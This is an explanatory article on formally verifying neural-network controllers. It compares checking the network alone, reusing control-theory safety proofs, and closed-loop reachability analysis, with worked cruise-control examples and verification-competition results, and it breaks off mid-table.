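# Verifying neural-network controllers: reusing control-theory safety proofs compared with analysing the network directly

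## Neural-network controllers and what a safety proof must show

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network that chooses the actions of a physical machine, such as how hard a car brakes, whether an aircraft climbs, or how much of a drug a patient receives. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the machine stays out of dangerous states in every situation within stated limits, including situations no engineer has tested. The subject draws on control theory, which supplies equations of motion and, for many machines, proofs that certain actions are safe, and on a branch of computer science that builds programs for proving properties of networks.

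### The closed loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers its equations of motion need, such as a position and a speed, or the concentration of a drug in the blood. The controller reads the state and computes an action, the plant moves under that action for a while, and the controller then reads the new state. This cycle is called a closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write one round of it as x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where x is the state, π the controller, f the plant and x⁺ the next state. Each action changes the state the controller reads next, so an action that looks harmless by itself can lead to a state that no later action can correct.

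A digital controller acts at intervals, and each action stays in force until the next. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), a study of highway driving, requires only that the controller run at least once every T seconds, at regular or irregular times. T limits the reaction time, not how long the safety guarantee lasts. The plant keeps moving between decisions, so a safety proof must cover every instant between them as well as the decisions themselves.

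### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control is a common test case for verification. In the version of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, one car follows another on a single lane, and the car in front keeps a constant speed. Let p be the gap between them in metres and v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the follower closes in. The plant then consists of two equations:

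p′ = v and v′ = a

The controller chooses a. A positive a means braking, at most B = 5 m/s², and a negative a means that the follower speeds up. The controller runs at least every T = 0.5 seconds. Safety means that p stays above 0. (Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 and B to 100 and give a the opposite sign; the values chosen here are nearer to those of a road car.)

If a stays fixed for t seconds, the gap becomes p + vt + at²/2 and its rate of change becomes v + at. A follower that is closing at 20 m/s and brakes fully takes 4 seconds to stop closing, and the gap shrinks by 40 metres in that time. In general, full braking shrinks the gap by v²/(2B) metres, so a closing car can still avoid a crash exactly when p > v²/(2B), or equivalently when 2Bp − v² is positive.

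### The network as a piecewise affine function

A feed-forward network passes its inputs through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed function to each result. In a ReLU network, the type that most verification programs handle, this function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer usually omits this function.

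Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It reads p and v, has two neurons, and returns a:

h₁ = max(0, 5 − p − 2v)

h₂ = max(0, −p − 2v)

a = h₁ − h₂

If p + 2v is at least 5, both neurons return zero and a = 0. If p + 2v lies between 0 and 5, only h₁ is active and a = 5 − p − 2v. If p + 2v is at most 0, both are active and their difference gives a = 5, which is full braking. The possible inputs therefore fall into three regions, and in each region the output is an affine function of the inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant).

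Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise affine function. It divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat sides and computes one affine function in each, with no jumps at the borders. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives this from the fact that a single neuron already computes such a function and that layers only add and compose these functions. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) had already shown the converse, that every continuous piecewise affine function can be written as a ReLU network. The first result matters most for verification. The network is simple to analyse within one region, and the difficulty lies in the number of regions, which in the worst case doubles with every added neuron.

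Designers have several reasons to prefer a network to a handwritten rule. Teuber and colleagues point out that a network can learn to balance goals that are hard to write as rules, such as passenger comfort, energy efficiency or few false alarms. Some networks imitate a slower method, such as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem before every action. One benchmark network for cruise control does this with five layers of 20 neurons each. In medicine, *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that network controllers do better than classical rules where the body's response is nonlinear and differs widely between patients.

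None of these ways of obtaining a network comes with a proof, and test drives are a poor substitute for one. If the two-neuron network starts at a gap of 30 metres, closing at 10 m/s, and runs every half second, the car coasts for one second, brakes fully for half a second, then brakes more and more gently as the gap settles towards 5 metres. Testing only this closing speed would reveal no problem.

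### Three questions about one network

At 20 m/s the same network fails. The table follows it from a gap of 45 metres.

| Time (s) | Gap p (m) | v (m/s) | Action a from here on (m/s²) | 2Bp − v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | −20 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 35 | −20 | 5 | −50 |
| 1 | 25.6 | −17.5 | 5 | −50 |
| 2 | 10.6 | −12.5 | 5 | −50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −7.5 | 5 | −50 |

The cars collide about 3.1 seconds after the start, at a relative speed of about 7 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped the follower with 5 metres to spare.

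A safety analysis could check three properties of this controller. The first is that the network obeys a given rule, for instance that its output always lies between 0 and 5, and this holds for all inputs. The second is that the closed loop stays safe for a stated time, say 3 seconds from this start, and this holds with a margin of 60 centimetres. The third is that the loop stays safe for ever, and this is false. Passengers care about the third property, which the first two do not establish.

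Network-only verification, also called open-loop verification, checks whether the network obeys a rule relating its inputs to its outputs, without modelling the plant. Reachability analysis checks whether the loop stays safe for a stated time by computing a set that contains every state the loop can reach in that time. It models the plant but reuses no earlier proof. Proof reuse addresses whether the loop stays safe forever. It starts from a control envelope, which is a rule with an existing control-theory proof that every controller obeying it is safe, and checks that the network obeys that rule. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions, which are functions of the state that control theorists use as certificates, also give guarantees without a time limit.

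Proof reuse thus relies on a check of the network alone, just like checking the harmless rule about outputs between 0 and 5. The difference is that the rule is chosen to imply safety, and finding such a rule does not involve the network.

### Horizons and invariants

A guarantee's horizon is the length of time it covers. A bounded horizon can be enough for a task that ends by itself. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of closed-loop tools. One of its benchmarks requires a small vehicle to reach a target region within 10 seconds, so a longer horizon would add nothing. A bounded horizon is less adequate for the cruise-control benchmark, where the car in front suddenly slows down and the tools must show that the follower keeps a safe distance over the next 5 seconds, because a real journey continues after that. Teuber and colleagues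 object more generally that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip, while the time bounds of closed-loop tools are in seconds rather than minutes or hours.

A longer computation does not remove the limit, since no finite number of steps amounts to for ever. The usual way out is an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. To prove safety for an unbounded horizon, one looks for a set with three properties:

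1. Every permitted starting state lies in the set.
2. From any state in the set, one round of controller and plant stays in the set throughout the round.
3. The set contains no unsafe state.

Safety for any number of rounds then follows by induction, and the proof examines only a single round.

For the car, consider the states with 2Bp > v², and suppose first that the controller always brakes fully. The quantity 2Bp − v² changes at the rate 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a), which is zero when a = B. So if 2Bp > v² holds at the start, it always holds, and since v² is never negative, p stays above 0. This proves safety for a journey of unlimited length. Teuber and colleagues write the condition with ≥ instead of >, but the inequality should be strict because full braking from a state with 2Bp = v² ends at a gap of exactly 0, which violates the requirement p > 0.

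The two-neuron network does not preserve this set. In the table, 2Bp − v² falls from 50 to −50 within the first half second, while the gap is still 35 metres. The crash comes 2.6 seconds later, but the network makes the mistake that causes it in the first round. Checking single rounds would have exposed this mistake without simulating what follows. A check on individual actions can therefore replace an analysis of the whole journey, provided that someone has proved the right invariant.

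The same pattern applies outside driving. Sirman and colleagues study a controller that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which damages the kidneys at high concentrations. Their invariant is that the concentration in the blood stays at or below a limit. If the current concentration plus the peak the next dose will add is within the limit, the invariant still holds after that dose, provided that each dose peaks before the next is given. Induction over the number of doses then extends the proof to a treatment of any length.

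### Soundness and completeness

A computer-generated proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists. It is complete if it always reaches an answer and never reports a violation when none exists. A safety claim requires a sound verifier. An incomplete one can still be used, but it may take more time and effort because it can answer "unknown" or report a violation that does not exist.

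The small network shows where incompleteness comes from. Suppose that p lies between 0 and 50 and v between −20 and 0, and that a program is to prove a ≤ 5. A quick method bounds each neuron separately, which gives 0 to 45 for h₁, 0 to 40 for h₂, and therefore −40 to 45 for a. These bounds are correct, but they are too loose for a sound program to confirm the rule, because the method ignores the fact that the two neurons rise and fall together. If the program instead divides the inputs into the three regions and uses the affine formula in each, it obtains the exact range of a, which is 0 to 5.

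Large verifiers work on the same principle with better bounds. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the leading programs first compute linear bounds, which are sound but may be too loose to settle whether the property holds. They then recover completeness by branch and bound, splitting the problem into smaller cases until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample.

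Soundness and completeness do not make up for verifying the wrong property. The car would crash even though a sound and complete verifier would certify that the two-neuron network returns values between 0 and 5.

### From network verifiers to reused proofs

Programs that could prove properties of realistic networks appeared with *Reluplex* (2017), a solver for linear arithmetic extended with ReLU constraints. Its developers tested it on the networks of a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported that it handled networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could. Sirman and colleagues count it among the first sound and complete verifiers for deep networks.

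Analysing a network on its own leaves out the plant, the physical system it controls. In *Verisig*, Ivanov and Weimer (2018) objected that techniques based on piecewise linear constraints cannot verify a closed loop, because those constraints do not capture nonlinear motion. Their own tool handled networks with sigmoid neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the ReLU. This curve solves a simple differential equation, so the tool could describe the network in the same form as the plant, and an existing reachability program could treat both as one system. Since 2019, the yearly comparison of verification tools has had a separate category for such closed loops. The category's eighth edition, in 2026, ran four tools on 12 benchmarks.

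Teuber and colleagues answered the objection differently in 2024 with VerSAILLE, a method that handles the nonlinear motion with a proof in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. They derive from that proof a condition on the network alone, which a network verifier then checks. Prebet and colleagues applied the method to highway driving in 2025, and Sirman and colleagues split the verification similarly for drug dosing in 2026, using a different proof system. Work on closed-loop analysis also continued. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues combined the motion of the plant and the neurons of the controller in a single graph, so that one branch-and-bound search can refine both. The graph covers a fixed number of time steps.

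## Verifying the network on its own

Network-only verification leaves out the plant and treats the controller as a function f from inputs to outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a property of such a function as a pair of conditions: a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

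for all x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

Verification programs search for a counterexample, an input x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it. To check the rule a ≤ 5 for the two-neuron network that controls the following car, the program looks for a pair (p, v) in the permitted range for which a > 5.

The inputs are real numbers, so no program can try them all. Verifiers rely on two main techniques instead, and one small function is enough to show both:

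y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between −1 and 2

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises with x until it reaches 1, and stays there, so its exact range is 0 to 1. Suppose a program has to prove that y ≤ 1. If it bounds each neuron separately, it gets 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, and therefore −1 to 2 for y, which is too wide to prove or disprove that y ≤ 1.

### Splitting each neuron into its two cases

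A ReLU neuron is either inactive (input at most 0) or active (input at least 0), and once the program has picked a case for every neuron, the whole network is affine. The search for a counterexample then reduces to a system of linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can decide. The small function has four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Values of x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
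| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x |
| active | active | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | none | none |

The last combination is impossible because it would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 at the same time. No row contains a y above 1, which proves the property. The splits at 0 and 1 also give the exact range.

Listing every combination is impractical for larger networks, since 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, therefore postpones the splits. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs, and at first treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables that may violate the ReLU. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a neuron only when repeated repairs fail. Its successor, Marabou, also splits on demand. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from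 logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records that combination and skips every later one that contains it.

These savings do not remove the worst case. A benchmark called SAT ReLU turns random propositional formulas into networks with one hidden layer, so that an input with the required output exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so probably no verifier can be fast on every ReLU network. Individual instances can still be easy. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 networks in this benchmark, whose formulas had up to 100 variables each.

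### Propagating linear bounds

The other technique encloses each neuron between two straight lines. Li and colleagues give the lines that α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, uses. If the input z of a neuron can lie anywhere between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for every α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no such enclosure, because it is already linear.

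In the example the first neuron has the input x, between −1 and 2, and the second has the input x − 1, between −2 and 1. An upper bound on y combines the upper line of the first neuron with the lower line of the second, which enters with a minus sign:

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1)

With α = 2/3, the x terms in the upper bound cancel, leaving y ≤ 4/3. The lower bound is y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/3, which becomes y ≥ −1/3 when α = 1/3. The resulting range, −1/3 to 4/3, is tighter than −1 to 2 because both lines are functions of the same x, which preserves the link between the two neurons. The verifier tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to them.

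For a deep network, the program works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It then substitutes the weighted sum that feeds each neuron and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is an affine function that lies below (or above) the output for every input in a box. The function's minimum (or maximum) over the box is at a corner, so the program can compute it directly. According to Li and colleagues, a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

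The bound of 4/3 still does not prove y ≤ 1, so the program uses branch and bound and splits the interval in half at x = 0.5. On the left half, the second neuron is always inactive, and the upper line of the first gives y ≤ (x + 1)/3, which is at most 0.5. On the right half, the first neuron is always active, so y = x − max(0, x − 1), and the second neuron's lower line with α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Both halves therefore satisfy the property. The lower bounds on the two halves are 0 and 0.5, so this single split also gives the exact range, [0, 1], even though the function does not bend at x = 0.5.

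A program can cut the inputs, as here, or split neurons into their two cases and compute new linear bounds for each. Cutting inputs suits controllers because they often have only a handful of inputs, whereas an image has thousands. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, can cut inputs on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. When α,β-CROWN cuts inputs, it usually picks the one with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Before any of this, it quickly searches for counterexamples by gradient descent. If time runs out before every piece is settled, the answer is "unknown".

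### Linear conditions and the VNN-LIB format

Cordeiro and colleagues note that the conditions P and Q are most commonly linear. This is because linear conditions leave the solvers with a linear program for each combination of active and inactive neurons. A condition such as 2Bp > v² would add a quadratic inequality to every combination, which the simplex method cannot handle. Bound propagation is more flexible, because Li and colleagues also give linear enclosures for products and sines, but the verifier still requires a box of inputs.

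The usual file format for queries, VNN-LIB, was shaped by these limits. A query file states the conditions, and a separate ONNX file holds the network. Cordeiro and colleagues classify version 1.0 as a subset of linear real arithmetic and criticise it for covering only one network at a time and for requiring users to negate their property by hand. A further restriction, on conditions that involve inputs and outputs together, is awkward for controllers because a useful rule relates the action to the state. To work around it, the designers of an aircraft-taxiing benchmark added connections that copy the network's inputs to its output. Another team, working on power grids, built the sines and squares in its condition into the network itself.

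Version 2.0 appeared in May 2026 with a formal grammar, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A term can be a constant, a variable, or a sum, difference or product of other terms, so variables can be multiplied together. The car's condition with B = 5, which is 10p − v² > 0, is therefore a legal expression. The grammar does not include division, square roots or sines. The new version also allows a query to cover several networks and to set conditions on hidden neurons.

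Sources disagree on whether the products are new. Roy and colleagues state that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) counts nonlinear operations among the improvements. There may be no definite answer, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool had its own parser.

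Tools may not be able to solve every legal query. Only five tools solved any of the 50 instances in the 2026 competition's nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, though α,β-CROWN solved them all.

### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

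α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 solved instances, or 94 per cent, made up of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it within two months using an AI coding assistant. PyRAT followed with 79 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without any branching, reached 46 per cent, so branch and bound and its refinements account for roughly half of what the best tools solve.

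One benchmark inflates these totals. safeNLP, which checks small sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, supplies 1,080 of the instances, and α,β-CROWN solved every one. Without it, the winner's share is 91 per cent and PyRAT's is 71. The individual benchmarks differ far more:

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice to aircraft on a collision course | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
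| cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |
| VGGNet16 | Image class under changes to pixels | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image class under changes to pixels | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 60% |
| ViT | Image class under changes to pixels | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% | 35% |

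A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN had no difficulty with the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, partly because some of its properties concern changes to very few pixels. The ViT networks are about two thousand times smaller but were harder to verify, partly because they are transformers, whose layers multiply and divide intermediate results as well as adding them. The ViT benchmark also excludes instances that a simple bounding method could settle.

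The shares are somewhat uncertain because the organisers usually do not know the right answers and credit a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false claim there.

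### One neighbourhood or the whole input space

Most of the image properties concern local robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if every x within a distance ε of x̂ satisfies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for small constants ε and δ. In the ViT benchmark, each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. A benchmark on indoor robots allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Each proof covers one photograph and small changes to it, so a different photograph needs a new proof.

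This is not enough for a controller, because the machine will visit states that nobody has listed. Covering the state space with small neighbourhoods is feasible only in low dimensions. Covering gaps up to 50 metres and closing speeds up to 20 m/s with squares of side 0.1 already requires 100,000 queries. Five inputs, each divided into 100 pieces, require ten billion.

Verifiers therefore start with one large box and split it only where necessary. Large boxes are harder to verify because more neurons can change sign and the straight lines fit less well. For a neuron whose input ranges from −r to r, the upper line lies r/2 above the true value at zero, so the error grows in proportion to the size of the box. Controllers have the advantage of few inputs.

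The cersyve benchmark tests this setting. Its properties must hold for every state in a bounded state space of two to six dimensions, whereas the usual benchmarks, according to its description, examine neighbourhoods of data points or parts of the state space. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. This is encouraging for controllers of this size, but 12 instances with at most six inputs are little evidence about larger ones.

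### The collision-avoidance properties

The field's oldest benchmark lies between these extremes. It comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose engineers had formulated requirements for their prototype networks. "Reluplex" (2017) turned these requirements into queries. The benchmark has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice (a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict"). The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

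Property 3, for example, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The precondition is an interval for each of the five inputs, and the postcondition compares the scores, so both are linear. The full benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

In the original experiments, instances took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, with a time limit of 116 seconds, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of this progress, since the winning tools run on graphics processors.

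Property 3 is a reasonable requirement, but it concerns the advice at a single moment. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on how they fly afterwards, which the query does not cover. Teuber and colleagues later checked related vertical-avoidance networks against a rule that had been proved safe, and found that the networks were safe in some scenarios and unsafe in others.

### A proved braking rule that does not prevent a crash

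The same gap is easy to see with the car. Substituting x = 11 − p in the small function and multiplying by 5 gives a braking controller:

a = 5 max(0, 11 − p) − 5 max(0, 10 − p)

The car coasts while the gap is above 11 metres, brakes harder as the gap shrinks from 11 to 10, and brakes fully at 10 metres or less. A verifier can prove the rule "brake fully whenever the gap is under 10 metres" without splitting into cases. For every such gap, both neurons are active, so a = 5(11 − p) − 5(10 − p) = 5, which is full braking, regardless of speed.

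A follower closing at 20 m/s still crashes, because it needs 40 metres to stop closing and has only 10. It collides about half a second after braking begins, at a relative speed of 17 m/s. Even braking at exactly 10 metres prevents a crash only for closing speeds below 10 m/s. The proof is correct, but the rule ignores how stopping distance depends on speed, which is a property of the plant.

A designer who knows this relation can write a better rule, such as requiring the car to brake fully when it closes at 20 m/s and the gap is at most 45 metres. The two-neuron controller that crashed from this gap breaks the rule, and the search for a counterexample would reveal the violation. For v = −20 and p between 40 and 45, that network returns a = 45 − p, which is less than full braking whenever the gap is above 40 metres.

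### What the method is good for

A failed check produces a counterexample, a specific input (here p = 45 and v = −20) that an engineer can feed to the network to see the wrong action, up to small differences in rounding. The VNN-COMP organisers confirm counterexamples the same way, by running the network once on a reference program. Claimed proofs are harder to confirm, and a longer-term goal of the organisers is to have proofs that an independent program can check. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can compute the complete set of violating inputs when an exact analysis is feasible. For a controller, this set shows the states in which it needs retraining or a backup.

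The method also works without equations of motion, whether they haven't been written yet or don't exist. Nobody has a differential equation for the images a camera will deliver, but a designer can still require that the network's output stay within the brakes' limits, or that it not jump when one pixel changes.

The largest role of network verification in control may be as a component of other methods, which reduce a question about the closed loop to one about a network. For example, the designers of the aircraft-taxiing benchmark replaced a controller with a set of linear models plus an error margin to make the closed loop easier to analyse. The replacement is valid only if the network's output stays within the margin, which can be checked on the network alone. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The cersyve benchmark goes further and puts the plant, the controller and a safety certificate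 into a single network file, so that a verifier built for networks without a plant can check whether one step of the closed loop stays inside an invariant set.

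## Computing where network and plant can go together

Reachability analysis covers the network and the plant together. For each round of the control loop, a program computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the rounds computed. The sets are usually larger than the true ones, because exact sets take too much computation, so an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm.

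### One round at a time

Each round has three steps:

1. Enclose the current states in a set of simple shape.
2. Enclose the network's outputs on that set, usually by bound propagation.
3. Enclose the plant's motion until the controller acts again. The states at the end of this motion start the next round.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) carry out the third step by adding the action to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero. They also divide the time between two decisions into shorter intervals and enclose the motion over each one, so the result covers every instant between the decisions.

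The two-neuron cruise controller from the earlier examples shows the procedure. Suppose the gap p starts between 44 and 46 metres, v starts between −20.5 and −19.5 m/s, and the program stores one interval for each.

| Time (s) | Gap p (m) | v (m/s) | Action a from here on (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 to 46 | −20.5 to −19.5 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 33.75 to 36.5 | −20.5 to −18.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 24.1 to 27.9 | −18 to −16 | 5 |
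| 2 | 8.6 to 14.4 | −13 to −11 | 5 |
| 3 | −1.9 to 5.9 | −8 to −6 | |

In the first round, p + 2v lies between 3 and 7, so the network returns a value between 0 and 2. From the second round on, p + 2v is negative for every state in the box, and the car brakes fully. The last row contains negative gaps, so the program cannot rule out a collision within 3 seconds.

In fact no car from this starting set crashes in that time, and the smallest gap at 3 seconds is 12.5 centimetres. The error comes from the first round, where the box combines a gap of 33.75 metres with a closing speed of 20.5 m/s. No car is in that state, because every car that starts at 44 metres has slowed to 19.5 m/s by then. The faster cars brake harder, and two separate intervals cannot represent this.

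A calculation that keeps the connection between the action and the starting values proves safety for 3 seconds. If a is the first action and full braking follows, the gap at 3 seconds is p + 3v + 1.375a + 15.625, where p and v are the starting values. Only the first neuron matters in the first round, and its linear lower bound gives a ≥ α(5 − p − 2v) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 8/11 the p terms cancel, so the gap is at least v + 20.625, which is at least 0.125 metres over the allowed starting values. The first collision occurs about 0.02 seconds after the 3-second mark.

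### How the error grows

Repetition makes such losses much worse. For example, suppose a plant has one state variable, x⁺ = x − 0.5u, and its controller returns u = x. The true state halves each round. If x lies between −r and r and the program treats u as an independent number in the same range, it computes a range of −1.5r to 1.5r for the next state. If x starts in [−1, 1], the computed bound after ten rounds is about 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

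The cure is to store u as a function of x. Then x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the computed set halves as it should. With a ReLU network this takes more care, because the program has only bounds on u. The network u = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes u = x with two neurons, and on [−r, r] both can change sign. If both lower lines use the slope parameter α, bound propagation gives

(α + ½)x − r/2 ≤ u ≤ (α + ½)x + r/2

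The resulting bounds are |u| ≤ (1 + α)r on the network's output and |x⁺| ≤ (1 − α/2)r on the next state. With α = 0, the bound on u is exact, but the bound on the state does not shrink. With α = 1, the bound on u is twice as large as necessary, but the bound on the next state is exact. The value of α that bounds the network's output most tightly therefore gives the loosest bound on the next state, which is a good reason to bound network and plant together.

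### Boxes, zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Tools differ mainly in the shape of the sets they store. In the following table, each ξ is an auxiliary number between −1 and 1 that several state variables can share.

| Shape | Description | Dependence between variables |
|---|---|---|
| Box | One interval for each variable | None |
| Zonotope | A centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own ξ | Linear |
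| Star set | A zonotope with linear constraints on the ξ | Linear, with cuts such as x ≥ 0 |
| Hybrid zonotope | A zonotope with linear equations, in which some ξ may only be −1 or 1 | Linear, in several separate pieces |
| Polynomial zonotope | A zonotope that also allows products of the ξ | Curved |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval for the error | Curved, except for the error |

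Every shape below the first row fixes the problem in the halving example with u = x. These shapes also avoid the wrapping effect, which makes boxes grow under repeated rotation. A box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it started, but if the program encloses the result in a new box after each turn, the last box is 16 times too wide. A zonotope rotates without error because the program only has to rotate its centre and vectors.

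ReLU neurons cause a different problem, because they bend the set where their input changes sign. Star sets can represent each side exactly, but every such neuron can double the number of sets. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep all the pieces in one hybrid zonotope, which uses binary variables to select a piece. Their sets are exact for a loop in which recurrent ReLU networks (networks with an internal memory) represent both the controller and the plant. They are therefore exact for a learned model of the plant. The user can cap the number of binary variables to limit the computation. The program then represents neurons exactly where a linear enclosure would be loosest, measured by area, and encloses the rest.

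Taylor models handle curved motion. For x′ = −x, with a starting value x₀ between −1 and 1 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the program approximates the solution by the polynomial x₀(1 − t) and tries an error bound of 0.006. It then inserts the polynomial with this error into the differential equation and integrates. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0056. Because this is less than 0.006, the bound is proven valid (the true maximum error is about 0.0048). If the result had exceeded the bound, the program would have tried a larger one.

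Most tools combine set representations. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both network and plant, while JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals or polytopes. Among the older tools, NNV is known for using star sets. POLAR carries Taylor models through the network, and Verisig uses them for both network and plant.

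Accounts differ on how much dependence remains when a Taylor model passes from the plant to the network. Shen and Chou write that POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically reduce the Taylor model to intervals at this step, whereas the CROWN-Reach team describes a symbolic combination of plant and network. Both may be right, because standard bound propagation needs a box as input but returns a linear function of the state, which a program can insert back into the Taylor model. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, avoids the box by treating the Taylor model's ξ-like variables as the network's inputs.

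### Cases that remain hard

With these shapes, DiffReach took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor to compute reachable sets for a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. The true excess is probably smaller, since samples miss some reachable states. The results were looser for an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, where the computed range of the hand was 1.8 to 2 times the sampled range. Cutting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the ratio to about 1.5.

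Long time horizons are a harder obstacle than large numbers of variables. Shen and Chou also computed reachable sets for a quadrotor with a neural controller over horizons up to five times longer than in their main tests. The sets became infinitely large for 42 per cent of the trajectories. Splitting the three orientation angles reduced this to 24 per cent and, at the longest horizon, cut the median volume of the remaining sets from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume. Penalising the size of the reachable set during training also produced tighter sets, but slightly reduced accuracy.

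Controllers that choose between distinct commands add another difficulty. The benchmark VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network scores nine possible next advisories. If the current set contains some states in which the system advises climbing and others in which it advises descending, a single convex set around both outcomes also contains level flight, which may be the only course that leads to a collision. The program therefore has to follow the two cases separately, and the number of cases can multiply every second, each time the system issues new advice.

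### The yearly comparison of closed-loop tools

The 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, the yearly comparison, kept the 12 benchmarks of the year before and ran CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues stress that it is not a ranking. The benchmarks bound the starting set as well as the time:

| Benchmark | Requirement | Width of the starting set | Control period | Horizon |
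|---|---|---|---|---|
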